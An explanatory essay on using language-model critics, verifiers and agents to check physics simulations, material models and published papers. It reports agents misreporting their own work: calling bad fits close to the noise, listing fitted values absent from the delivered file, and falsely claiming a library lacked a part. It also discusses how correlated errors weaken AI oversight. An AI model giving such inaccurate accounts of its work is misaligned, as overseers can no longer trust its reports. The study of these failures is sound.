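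Self-review is the closest the study comes to using a language model as a judge, but the model reviewed and repaired the file in one step and gave no separate verdict. The table shows the average score after repair for the four models tested with both kinds of specification. The score is the weighted share of checks that the file passes when compared with the expert's version.

| Language model | Own specification: self-review | Own specification: verifier | Expert specification: self-review | Expert specification: verifier |
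|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.911 |

When the language model wrote the specification, the verifier's list did clearly worse than self-review for three of the seven models and clearly better for two. With the expert's specification, it did better for all four models tested. Even a verifier that compares the file with the specification perfectly can make the file worse if the specification is wrong. Suppose the language model gives the wall's conductivity correctly as 2 in the file but as 0.2 in the specification. The verifier reports a violation, and the repair changes the correct 2 to 0.2.

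To test this explanation, Song and colleagues corrected the extracted specifications in steps. For GPT-5.4, the verifier trailed self-review by 0.037 at first, matched it after they had fixed a third of the correctable errors, and led by 0.038 after they had fixed all of them. The other two models they tested showed the same trend.

With an expert specification, the verifier has a modest advantage over self-review, between 0.018 and 0.038. For three of the four models, replacing their own specification with the expert's improved self-review by more than the verifier then added. This partly reflects the design, because the expert's specification is also the answer key for the score. Still, it suggests that effort spent getting the specification right may improve results more than effort spent checking against it.

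In the first version, the score gives a missing time derivative a weight of 4 and a missing source a weight of only 0.7. A simulation could therefore omit all the wall's heating and still score fairly high, so the individual violations are more informative than the average.

### Experts also write wrong specifications

Song and colleagues had to correct 34 of their 220 expert files because 38 reaction terms had the wrong sign. In MOOSE, a positive multiplier in these terms means the substance is consumed, which is easy to get backwards. A substance that should decay at a rate of 0.5 per second would fall to about 22% of its starting amount after three seconds, but with the sign reversed it would grow to 4.5 times its starting amount. A verifier working from the uncorrected file would have approved the growth and flagged the decay.

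Similarly, when Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the tasks that the best proprietary model had failed, they found roughly as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference programs as the model made on the rigid-body tasks. A mismatch between file and specification therefore means only that one of them is wrong, and a pipeline that always changes the file will sometimes change a correct file to match a faulty specification.

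The verifier would miss some mistakes because it translates the expert's file and the generated file with the same table. If the table lists two different terms as equivalent, swapping them produces no mismatch. The method also requires a simulator whose input shows which equations it solves. Song and colleagues consider it suitable for several other simulation languages, such as FEniCS and FreeFEM, but not directly for OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow.

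### Giving the language model less to write

Letting ordinary code write the parts that follow from the request can also reduce these errors. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) did this in *Reliability by Architecture* for underground storage of carbon dioxide, using the simulator GEOS. They identify four ways language models fail at such work, and their workflow has a countermeasure for each.

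| Failure | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator can't accept the input | Obsolete syntax | Current documentation and working examples in the prompt, then automatic correction |
| Valid parts don't fit each other or the request | A plausible permeability in the wrong rock layer | Code calculates dependent values and compares the input with the request |
| A correction breaks something that worked | Rewriting a file to remove warnings also removes the event that drives the solver | Small edits that must pass checks before the next run |
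| A finished run hides a wrong setup | Injection at the wrong rate | Checks on the results, for physics and for agreement with the request |

Taverniers and colleagues tested the first two countermeasures on two flow problems, with ten attempts at each. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a structurally valid file in 5 of 20 attempts. Documentation and examples raised this to 20 of 20, but none of the resulting simulations met all the requirements. Automatic correction of the structure didn't change that. When ordinary code also calculated the initial state and the well pressures, all 20 succeeded. But the team had developed the code partly on these two problems, so the result doesn't show how well the workflow would handle a new one.

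Their injection example resembles the wall without its heat source. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, about 252 million kg in total, and then stop. The generated files set the rate at 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection. The conservation check still passed because the amount stored underground rose by exactly the amount injected.

Checks on the results can miss an impossible input. Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in a valid file and switched off the checks that normally come before a run. Five defects stopped the simulation or failed a physics check afterwards. The other two passed. One was a negative rock density, which went unnoticed because the check covered fluid density. The other was a sealing layer as permeable as the storage layer beneath it, which made no difference to the simulated output over the period tested.

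### What a critic could add

The verifier needs a specification in a form that code can compare, but most requests are written in prose. A critic agent can read prose, so it could check requirements that nobody has turned into code. Taverniers and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 pairs of files. One file in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted an explicit requirement that their existing checks did not cover.

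The critic found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the 12 valid files, sending the other 11 to human review. A critic that objected to every file would have done almost as well. If one file in ten were faulty, about 89% of this critic's objections would concern valid files. Taverniers and colleagues had required in advance that it approve at least 11 valid files, so they left it out of their main results. The test is small, but it shows that the language model could find contradictions that the coded checks missed.

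Without a written specification, a critic has to judge whether a result is plausible, and a wrong simulation can look very plausible. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe how a researcher with no background in the field used GPT and Claude to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, from methane in a hot tube. The gas expands about fourfold as it warms, so the equation for the methane must include the gas density ρ:

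∇·(ρuY) instead of ∇·(uY),

where u is the gas velocity and Y is the methane's share of the gas by mass. Both models used the second form. In one dimension and without diffusion, that form keeps uY constant, so Y drops to a quarter when the gas speeds up fourfold, although heating doesn't change the composition of a gas. In the simulation, Y fell to about 27% of its value at the inlet. It looked exactly as if the growing graphene had used up the methane.

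A second group of errors made the graphene cover the surface about 200 times too fast. One error was leaving out the factor that slows growth as free surface runs out. Through three revisions, the AI assistant defended the results with arguments about the relative speeds of reaction and transport. *PRBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers. It similarly reports that when a program finishes without an error but gives a wrong result or none, agents rarely trace the cause and usually accept the output.

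Chiang and He dealt with this by setting a numerical criterion before each stage of the work and not counting the assistant's explanations as evidence. For example, with the surface reaction switched off, the methane share must be the same throughout the tube. The faulty equation fails that test, however plausible the explanation that graphene uses up methane. Writing such a test requires knowledge of the physics but not a complete specification, so a critic agent could propose it before anyone has seen a result, and running the simulation would then determine whether the model passes.

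## Models that pass the checks and are still the wrong model

Physical constraints rule out impossible models, but many possible ones remain. The spring laws F = 2x and F = 3x both give zero force at zero displacement and conserve energy, yet at most one can describe a given spring. Choosing among the remaining models requires measurements, and sometimes measurements are not enough.

### Brain tissue: every constraint met, a poor fit

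Tacke and colleagues ran the Creator–Inspector pair ten times on each dataset and picked the most accurate model that passed all the validators. The table compares the R² of these models on brain tissue with that of the best expert-designed model.

| Load | Opus pair | Kimi pair | Expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Compression | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Shear | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

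The Opus pair's model explains less than half of the variation in tension. CSGA's law for the same tissue has a higher R², but it wrongly predicts stress in a sample that has been rotated without being deformed.

Brain tissue resists compression much more strongly than stretching. Tacke and colleagues attribute the poor fit to their own instructions, which required the Creator to build every energy on invariants. The expert model instead uses the principal stretches, the stretches along the three perpendicular directions in which a deformation involves no shear.

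This asymmetry is hard to capture with invariants because their values are nearly the same in tension and compression. A strip stretched by 10% has I1 = 3.028 and I2 = 3.026, and a strip compressed by 10% has I1 = 3.032 and I2 = 3.035. An energy that rises smoothly with both invariants has nearly the same slopes in the two states, so the force needed to compress the strip is only 1.2 to 1.5 times the force needed to stretch it. An energy that sums 1/λ¹⁸ over the three principal stretches gives a ratio of 3.5. Both kinds of energy can satisfy all nine constraints, so an Inspector that checks only the constraints can pass either.

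Abdolazizi, Aydin and colleagues had already compared these choices on the same brain data, using another type of network, in *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025). Principal stretches gave the best fit. The network built on I1 and I2 fitted tension and shear well but compression poorly, while the Opus model has the opposite weakness. Both results would be expected if an energy built on I1 and I2 can match tension or compression but not both.

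Tacke and colleagues did not rerun the agents with principal stretches, so it is unclear whether the agents would then have matched the experts. In December 2025, Tacke and colleagues had reported R² values of at least 0.95 on all three loads for o3's networks, which nobody had checked against the nine constraints. This earlier result doesn't prove that the constraints reduce accuracy, because the two studies also used different language models and prompts.

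The selected models did well on the other materials. Both pairs fitted the two rubber datasets almost perfectly. For pig skin, the average R² over ten stress curves was 0.90 for the Opus pair and 0.80 for the Kimi pair, compared with 0.83 for an expert model. The expert model was trained on all the data, whereas Tacke and colleagues held back a fifth of it from the agents' models.

On the synthetic rubber, Tacke and colleagues could also compare the models on loads between and beyond those used for training. The expert model's errors grew noticeably at large stretches but stayed well under 5%. The generated models showed no visible loss of accuracy.

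### Hiring an agent to model a machine

The misfit on brain tissue is at least visible in the R² values. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) looked for faults that a good fit hides. They treated each agent like an engineering office, giving it a device's description and measurements and getting back a model and a report.

The agents wrote their models in Modelica, a language for describing machines with equations. Its standard library contains parts such as resistors, springs and gears, and both the parts and the connections between them obey conservation of energy. The agents had to build the physics from these parts, but they chose which ones to use and wrote their own programs to fit the numbers. Each run was a single attempt without feedback.

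For four of the tasks, Frochte and Schmidt generated the measurements from a hidden reference model and added noise.

| Task | Measured | What the agent had to work out from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | Position and speed | That something damps the motion |
| Sled on a spring | Position | That there is friction, and of what kind |
| Electric motor with a flywheel | Current and speed | An electrical property (inductance) whose effect barely exceeds the noise |
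| Battery, motor, gear and brake | Battery current and output speed | Why the speed slowly falls in long runs (the battery is discharging) |

The fifth device was a real switching magnet, an electromagnet that pulls a metal plate shut, with laboratory measurements and no reference model.

Frochte and Schmidt graded each delivery in separate layers:

| Layer | What a delivery needs to pass |
|---|---|
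| Conformance | The file compiles and builds the physics from permitted library parts |
| Parameters | The fitted values are close to the reference values |
| Behaviour | For every output, the typical error is at most √2 times the noise |
| Energy | The motor turns exactly as much electrical power into mechanical power as it takes in |
| Reading | The magnet's builder finds the structure sound and reusable |

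The threshold of √2 allows the model's own error to be as large as the noise, since the squares of the two errors add. A run counted as solved if it passed the conformance and behaviour checks. Frochte and Schmidt also compared each file with the report that came with it.

Frochte and Schmidt tested 16 configurations, each a language model with the software that lets it work as an agent. After three tasks, they dropped the seven that had never met the behaviour threshold. The other nine made 138 runs on the four simulated tasks.

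| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 80 |
| Failed conformance | 11 |
| The file did not contain the fitted values | 2 |
| Error above the threshold on the data used for fitting | 39 |
| Error above the threshold only on the validation experiment | 6 |

Two configurations, Opus 5 in Claude Code and gpt-5.6-sol in Codex, solved all four tasks in every run. But each had only three to five runs per task, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

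### Two kinds of friction in the same data

The 22 solved models of the battery-driven machine differ in how it loses energy. The hidden reference uses viscous friction, whose torque grows in proportion to speed, but some agents used a constant friction torque. The table compares the two friction torques at the output shaft, using the reference values and the constant of 17.36 N·m that Frochte and Schmidt found to match them.

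| Output speed | Viscous friction | Constant friction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rad/s | 16.7 N·m | 17.4 N·m |
| 35 rad/s | 14.6 N·m | 17.4 N·m |
| 10 rad/s | 4.2 N·m | 17.4 N·m |

After startup, the machine's speed stayed within 15% of its average in every experiment. At those speeds, the two torques differ by only a few newton metres, while the brake applies 50 to 600. Frochte and Schmidt fitted both versions to the data, and each had errors of at most 1.03 times the noise.

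This is a problem of identifiability. *Think before you fit* (2025) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter values lead to different distributions of the observed data. The same question applies to models with different structures, and here constant and viscous friction do predict slightly different data. Over about 14,000 measured values, constant friction increases the sum of squared errors, in units of the noise, by about 300, which raises the typical error by roughly 1%. A statistician who knew the noise exactly would prefer viscous friction, but a threshold that allows errors 41% above the noise accepts both.

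A better experiment would separate the two friction laws more easily than a tighter threshold would. Frochte and Schmidt found that changing the brake load helps only if the load nearly stops the machine, at about four times the current. Another option would be to release the brake, disconnect the battery and let the machine coast from 40 rad/s. By the reference values, it would stop after about 12 seconds with constant friction, but would still be turning at 15 rad/s at that point with viscous friction. Neither law breaks a physical constraint, but a critic that noticed the second possible law could propose the coasting test.

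The choice of model matters when someone uses it outside the conditions it was fitted to. *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission* (2022) describes a dengue model for which two parameter sets fitted the case numbers about equally well but predicted very different numbers after an intervention.

Frochte and Schmidt saw a milder version of this with the sled. They raised either the mass or the spring stiffness by half, both in the simulated device and in the 19 delivered models that had passed the behaviour layer. Only six stayed within the threshold, though most of the others missed it narrowly. On the mass-and-spring and motor tasks, where the data determined the structure better, all 39 passing models also passed on the altered device.

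### A motor that creates energy

Some models remain indistinguishable however many measurements of the same kind one collects. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, equal to a constant kₑ times its speed. Its torque is a constant kₜ times the current. For a permanent-magnet motor, energy conservation requires the two constants to be equal. Suppose that someone measures only the current and speed, and that two models of a steadily running motor have the following values:

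| | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 24 V | 12 V |
| Resistance | 1 Ω | 0.5 Ω |
| kₑ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| kₜ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Current at 200 rad/s | (24 − 20)/1 = 4 A | (12 − 10)/0.5 = 4 A |
| Torque | 0.4 N·m | 0.4 N·m |
| Electrical power converted | 20 V × 4 A = 80 W | 10 V × 4 A = 40 W |
| Mechanical power | 80 W | 80 W |

Halving the voltage, the resistance and the back-EMF constant kₑ together leaves the current and the torque unchanged at any speed. If the inductance is halved too, this also holds while the current is changing. The faulty model therefore fits exactly as well as the sound one, but it produces twice as much power as it takes in.

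One agent delivered such a model of the battery-driven machine. The library's motor part uses one constant for both equations, but the agent rebuilt the part from simpler blocks and fitted the two constants separately, getting kₑ = 0.614 and kₜ = 1.158. In a 20-second simulation, the motor took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and produced 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. The model's errors were still at most 1.03 times the noise, and it also passed five experiments that no agent had seen.

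*Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains that more informative data can fix a practical lack of identifiability, as with the friction, but can fix a structural one like this only if the data include a different measured quantity. Measuring the battery voltage would expose the faulty motor. The energy check also exposes it without further measurements, so here a physical constraint distinguishes between two models that the existing data cannot separate.

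But someone has to think of a constraint before a critic can check it. Frochte and Schmidt added the energy check only after a delivered model prompted them to consider it. That model had failed conformance for an unrelated reason, because the agent had written its own equation for the battery's charge. If the agent had used a library part instead, the model would have counted as solved even though it created energy. The energy check found this fault in only one of the 68 models that contained a motor.

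### Two magnets that behave alike

For the switching magnet, Frochte and Schmidt compared nine features of the simulated motion and current with the measurements, including how long the magnet takes to close and release and how fast the plate moves. Of the 35 runs with the original description, 14 produced a conforming model that matched the measurements on all nine.

The device's builder then read seven of the delivered models without knowing which language model had written each one. Two of them, from Opus 5 and Kimi K3, met every feature. The builder had also rated the behaviour of both as good or reasonable on 29 of 30 criteria, and considered the difference between them too small to matter.

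The Opus model represents the geometry of the magnet's iron parts and the gaps between them. Its two pole radii, 5.35 and 11.67 mm, are close to the measured 4.9 and 11.5 mm. The Kimi model has no outer pole, includes a 68 mm width that corresponds to nothing in the device, and double-counts the small air gap that remains after closing.

The builder would adapt the Opus model to a magnet with different dimensions, but would refit the Kimi model from scratch. If a designer widens a pole by a millimetre, they can change the corresponding number in the Opus model. Because the Kimi model has only fitted values that happened to match the old magnet, refitting it would require measuring a new magnet. This is one expert's judgement, and nobody built a redesigned magnet to test it.

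A more informative description also improved the structure. When the agents received the builder's scale drawing, four of five Opus runs used a pole radius within 1% of the measured value. The text didn't give the radius, so the agents must have read it off the drawing.

### What the agents knew when they delivered

A simple test could have detected most failures on the simulated tasks. In 39 of the 58 failed runs, the error exceeded the threshold even on the data the agent had used for fitting. The median error was 3.6 times the noise. The task text didn't mention the threshold, but it gave the noise level and asked for the errors, so the agents could have seen the problem just by dividing the error by the noise level.

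In 37 of these runs, the agent's own figures were above the threshold. The agent mentioned an error above the noise or a limitation of the structure in 23 reports but delivered the model anyway. In ten other reports, it described the fit as close to the noise, which was wrong by its own numbers.

Many of these bad fits came from how the agents interpolated the applied force, which they received as values 0.05 seconds apart. Drawing straight lines between the values turns a sudden push into a gradual one, and the fitting routine compensates by changing the physical parameters. On the mass-and-spring task, eight runs from three language models estimated the mass about 1.05% too low, which led to errors on the validation experiment about 12 times the noise. Since different language models made the same mistake, using another one as the critic might not be enough to catch it.

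The reports were also unreliable about the files. In two runs, the report listed the fitted values but the file still contained the starting values. One of these reports gave every parameter to within 0.1% of the reference, while the delivered file had an error 750 times the noise. Six models of the battery-driven machine passed the behaviour check but broke the library rule, and none of their reports mentioned it. One agent claimed the library had no suitable battery part, although it has two.

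Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of task and configuration that had often produced bad fits, this time stating the threshold in the task text. In 23 of 24 runs, the agent compared its errors with the threshold, and no agent described a fit above it as close to the noise. Thirteen of the 24 runs solved the task, while none of the nine runs with the original text did. Every successful run reconstructed the force by some method other than straight lines. The agents could use the threshold to tell that something was wrong, but they still had to find the cause themselves.

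## Critics without a fixed list: physics problems and published papers

The nine constraints on rubber, the Judge Agent's gates and the error threshold that Frochte and Schmidt added to their task text all define in advance what counts as a fault. Most scientific work has no such list. A derivation in quantum field theory or a published paper about galaxies can be wrong in ways that nobody has written down, so a critic agent has to decide what to check.

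### A critic that has the solution

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) studied such a critic with a system called SCALAR. One language model, the Actor, attempts a problem. A second, the Critic, comments on the attempt, and the Actor tries again, up to four times in all. A third, the Judge, grades every attempt out of 100, with 50 points for correctness and 10 each for rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency. An attempt passes if it earns at least 80 points, including at least 40 for correctness, and its final answer matches the reference solution.

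The Critic has no list of constraints, but it has the reference solution, which it must not reveal. Niarchos and colleagues therefore compare the setup to tutoring. This setup tests whether an Actor can use good criticism, but not whether a critic could find the errors without the solution.

The three problems come from graduate textbooks. The first is to calculate a propagator, a function that describes how strongly a quantum field's values at two points are correlated, for points that no light signal can connect. The second is to calculate the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones. The third, from string theory, is to calculate the coefficients that describe how a product of two fields behaves as they approach each other.

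Each Actor went through 900 dialogues, 300 per problem. The table shows how many ended in a pass when QwQ-32B, an open model, acted as the Judge.

| Problem | Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Critic | DeepSeek-R1 8B, with the 70B version as Critic | DeepSeek-R1 70B in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagator | 88.0% | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Particle lifetime | 86.6% | 54.3% | 90.7% |
| String theory | 30.9% | 34.0% | 41.7% |

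With the 70B model in both roles, the average score rose from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 on the last. The 8B Actor gained almost the same amount. Some of this gain may not come from the criticism. A dialogue ends as soon as an attempt passes, so an Actor whose scores merely fluctuated would also finish higher on average than it started. Comparing these results with those of Actors that retry without comments would separate the two effects.

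On the string theory problem, once an attempt by either DeepSeek Actor scored about 63 points, another round of comments no longer raised the score on average, even though the Critic had the full solution. A critic that can identify the errors exactly may still be unable to get the author to fix them.

The grading was also less certain than the table suggests. QwQ and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Haiku's 300 dialogues about string theory with the reference solution, but QwQ passed 30.9% and Sonnet only about 1%. Niarchos and colleagues used QwQ for the main comparison because its scores broadly agreed with their own reading of selected transcripts.

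### Does harsher criticism help?

The Critic followed one of five prompts. Four set its style: adversarial (challenge claims aggressively), strict (flag errors precisely), pedagogical (ask guiding questions), and lenient (offer gentle suggestions and accept partial progress). The fifth left the style open.

On the two field theory problems, Haiku's average score was higher with the pedagogical, lenient and open feedback styles than with the strict and adversarial ones (p ≈ 0.001). But the share of dialogues that ended in a pass did not differ clearly between styles (p = 0.27). Half of the points reward something other than a correct result, so the gentler feedback may have improved the write-up more than the physics.

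For the DeepSeek Actors, feedback style had no clear effect on either measure. Lenient feedback did slightly better for both, and strict or adversarial feedback was not reliably the best in any setting. Making the Critic harsher didn't help, even though SCALAR's Critic could compare each step with the solution, which should have kept its objections accurate.

Niarchos and colleagues describe the contrast as one between a stronger Critic guiding a weaker Actor and two models from the same family. That can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku and Sonnet also belong to one family, Anthropic's Claude, and the 8B DeepSeek Actor also had a much larger Critic. With three pairings and three problems, it is hard to tell which property of the models made the difference.

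Instructions about the Actor's character had even less effect. Niarchos and colleagues tried 12 combinations, such as a meticulous expert or a sceptical student. For the 70B model, average scores ranged only from 69.4 to 74.1, a spread no larger than chance would produce.

### Checks that need no solution

An open research problem has no reference solution to give the Critic. Niarchos and colleagues suggest that a physicist could then take over part of the Critic's role, and they recommend concrete questions about units, limits, symmetries, known special cases and missing factors. A critic agent could also use these questions as a short general list.

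The propagator problem shows how much such a list can catch. The correct answer is mK₁(mr)/(4π²r), where m is the particle's mass, r is the distance, and K₁ is a standard function that falls off exponentially at large distances. Particle physicists measure mass in inverse lengths, so the answer has units of 1/length². As the mass approaches zero, the answer must approach the known massless result, 1/(4π²r²). The table applies these checks to the correct answer and three wrong ones.

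| Proposed answer | Right units | Right massless limit | Exponential fall-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| mK₁(mr)/(4π²r) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K₁(mr)/(4π²r) | No | No | Yes |
| mK₁(mr)/(2π²r) | Yes | No, twice too large | Yes |
| e⁻ᵐʳ/(4π²r²) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last answer is 39% too small at a distance of r = 1/m, but it passes all three checks, so a critic that used only the general list would approve it.

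A check specific to this problem would catch it. Away from r = 0, the propagator G must satisfy the field's own equation, which for a function of r alone is

G″ + 3G′/r = m²G.

At r = 1/m, the last answer makes the left side of the equation twice the right side. The critic can check this with a few lines of code, without knowing the solution. But it has to identify this equation as the relevant test, which it can't do from a general list.

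### When the answer key is wrong

A reference solution can contain a mistake. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, re-examine six widely used physics tests for language models. In four of the tests, automatic grading had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on a total of 250 questions. The physicists reviewed these questions and found that the model had made a real physics error on 12 of them.

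| Test | Questions rejected | Faulty question or key | Correct answer graded as wrong | Real error by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Many of the grading mistakes came from ordinary code. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth ball of weight P on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key has √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, at about 0.136P, but the grading program gave the answer zero points because it compares how expressions are written. A program that inserted a value for P and compared the results would have accepted it. As with the mirror-image test for rubber, how well a fixed program works depends on the relation it tests.

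Missing assumptions caused other faults. A question in CritPt, a collection of research-level problems, asks for the energy of a magnetic model without stating whether its constants multiply a standard set of matrices or the same matrices divided by two. The energy contains products of two matrices, so the two readings give answers that differ by a factor of four, and either could be correct.

Ansari and colleagues had no access to CritPt's official solutions, so the physicists derived their own for 56 of the 70 questions. Using those solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions before the physicists had reworded any of them. The published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set.

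Language models make more mistakes in physics than the figure of 12 in 250 suggests. The count covers only questions on which every attempt failed. This favours questions with faulty answer keys, because a correct answer to one is marked wrong every time. It also leaves out mistakes that the model makes in only one attempt out of four. After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 21% of its attempts. These questions also all have a definite final answer. When the same group gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents fully solved none of them.

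Errors in an answer key matter more as the author becomes more accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100. If the author gets 40 of the others wrong, the key causes only 5 of the 45 mismatches. If the author gets only 2 wrong, the key causes 5 of the 7. Some language models have already reached this range on well-defined problems. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on 50 research problems in theoretical physics. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the organisers had asked colleagues for unpublished findings, so the model cannot have memorised the solutions.

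A study that scores a critic against a faulty answer key will count some correct objections as false alarms. A faulty key can also mislead a critic that works from it, just as a faulty specification misled the MOOSE verifier. SCALAR's critic works from a key, but the risk is small for its well-known textbook problems. On HLE-Physics, however, at least 86 of the 202 questions had a wrong key, an ambiguity or some other defect.

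### A second reader who makes the same mistakes

Without a trustworthy answer key, a critic could solve the problem itself and flag any answer that differs from its own. This works only if the author and critic tend to make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options per question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Counting only shared failures keeps two good models from looking similar just because both are often right.

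By this measure, the models' errors are correlated, and the correlation is substantially higher for models that are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The paper acknowledges a weakness in the measure, which treats all wrong options alike even though some are closer to the truth and good solvers may all tend to choose them. Part of the agreement may therefore be due to the questions rather than a flaw the models share. This distinction hardly matters to a user of critic agents, because the critic approves the wrong answer in either case.

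Suppose that an author and a critic each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. The critic misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the critic gets one of the author's ten questions wrong and has a one-in-three chance of choosing the same option. If their mistakes are related, it might get six of the ten wrong and agree with the author on 80% of those:

- Unrelated mistakes: 10 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.3 errors missed
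- Related mistakes: 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 errors missed

When the critic tends to get the same questions wrong as the author, its recall drops from 97% to 52%. It still answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, so testing it alone would not reveal the drop. Its false alarms also fall, from nine to four, because fewer of its mistakes are on questions that the author got right. This can make it seem less troublesome than an independent critic.

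The agreement rate corresponds only to the last factor in each line. The factor before it, how often the critic fails where the author has failed, matters just as much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a broader measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probability each model assigns to every option. It studies how similarity between models affects a language model that judges others.

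In the Yale data, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. It made four attempts at each of the 116 HLE-Physics questions that survived the review, and 21.3% of those attempts failed. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, all four would fail on 0.2% of the questions, or about a quarter of one question. All four actually failed on ten questions. Asking the same model again would therefore leave many of its errors undetected.

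On some problems, the model made the same mistake in all four attempts. One problem was to add three numbers that arise in counting diagrams. Each time, the model found the correct numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, so it answered 0.09 instead of 192. Another problem was about where the pieces of a projectile land after it explodes in flight. Each time, the model used the rule that the pieces' centre of mass continues along the original path. But the pieces can hit the ground at different times, so their landing points don't show where they all were at any one moment.

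A critic from another developer may avoid some of these mistakes, but not necessarily all, as the distorted force in Frochte and Schmidt's experiment showed. Sharing the author's backbone doesn't always make a critic lenient, either. Of the sampled models that the Opus Inspector flagged without validators, 97% were sound. This doesn't show whether the Creator also misunderstood the violations that the Inspector missed, and testing an Inspector from another developer would help answer that.

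### The claim of 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in published physics papers, most of them still uncorrected. He said that 150,000 papers had been indexed and 50,000 audited. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), written by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examined what these numbers referred to.

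The audit screened about 50,000 papers only for signs such as copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. It checked 659 papers in depth, including the 200 most cited. The 872 errors in the headline came from these 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 major errors per paper.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, already knew some of the papers and looked at a few of the audit's claims about them. The first claim concerns a 2015 paper about galaxies' metallicity, the share of their gas made up of elements heavier than helium. The paper's simulations roughly reproduce how metallicity depends on a galaxy's mass and how that relation changed over time. Astronomers use a calibration to infer metallicity from the light of glowing gas, and different calibrations give different values. The audit's objection was that the simulations'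 agreement with observations depends on mixing calibrations.

Torrey thinks the paper's claim of a match is perhaps generous, but is supported by evidence and is not an error. The audit's proposed correction relies heavily on one calibration, which specialists generally avoid doing because every calibration has known uncertainties. Torrey is not an obvious defender of the paper, having co-written one of the studies that criticise its claim. The disagreement is about how much to conclude from uncertain measurements, which no calculation would settle.

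### Does the supernova method conserve momentum?

The fourth claim on the audit's list, which Durrett also disputes, is about a physical constraint. *How to Model Supernovae in Simulations of Star and Galaxy Formation* (2017), by Philip Hopkins and colleagues, describes an algorithm for passing the effects of an exploding star on to the surrounding gas in a simulation. According to its abstract, the algorithm "ensures manifest conservation of mass, energy, and momentum". The audit's objection is that applying a boost separately to each neighbouring piece of gas breaks the exact conservation of momentum.

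A star at rest has no momentum, so the momentum its explosion gives to the gas in different directions must add up to zero. In the first stage of the explosion, hot gas drives a growing shell outwards, which increases the momentum in every direction. Simulations of whole galaxies often divide the gas into pieces too large to show this stage, so the program compensates by multiplying the momentum by a boost factor.

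Suppose there are only two neighbours, and the explosion gives the left one a momentum of −1 and the right one +1. The possible outcomes are as follows:

| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boost | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Both boosted by 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Left boosted by 3, right by 2 | −3 | +2 | −1 |

In the last case, the gas as a whole starts to drift to the left although nothing outside has pushed it. The audit's reasoning is therefore correct if the program gives neighbours different boosts and no later step corrects the total, and wrong otherwise. Even when it is correct, an imbalance far smaller than the simulation's other numerical errors would contradict the word "exact" but would hardly be a major error.

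Unlike the dispute about metallicity, this one can be tested numerically. Someone could run the algorithm on a few neighbours with unequal densities and compare the total momentum before and after. A validator works this way, and if the audit had included such a test with the objection, astrophysicists would have had a number to check.

### How many objections to expect by chance

Torrey's reading casts doubt on the headline number but doesn't provide a better estimate. Torrey chose familiar papers, so the claims were not a random sample. Even if two randomly drawn claims had both been false alarms, up to 78% of the 872 could still be correct. Specialists could estimate the share of real errors to within about ten percentage points by checking 100 randomly drawn claims.

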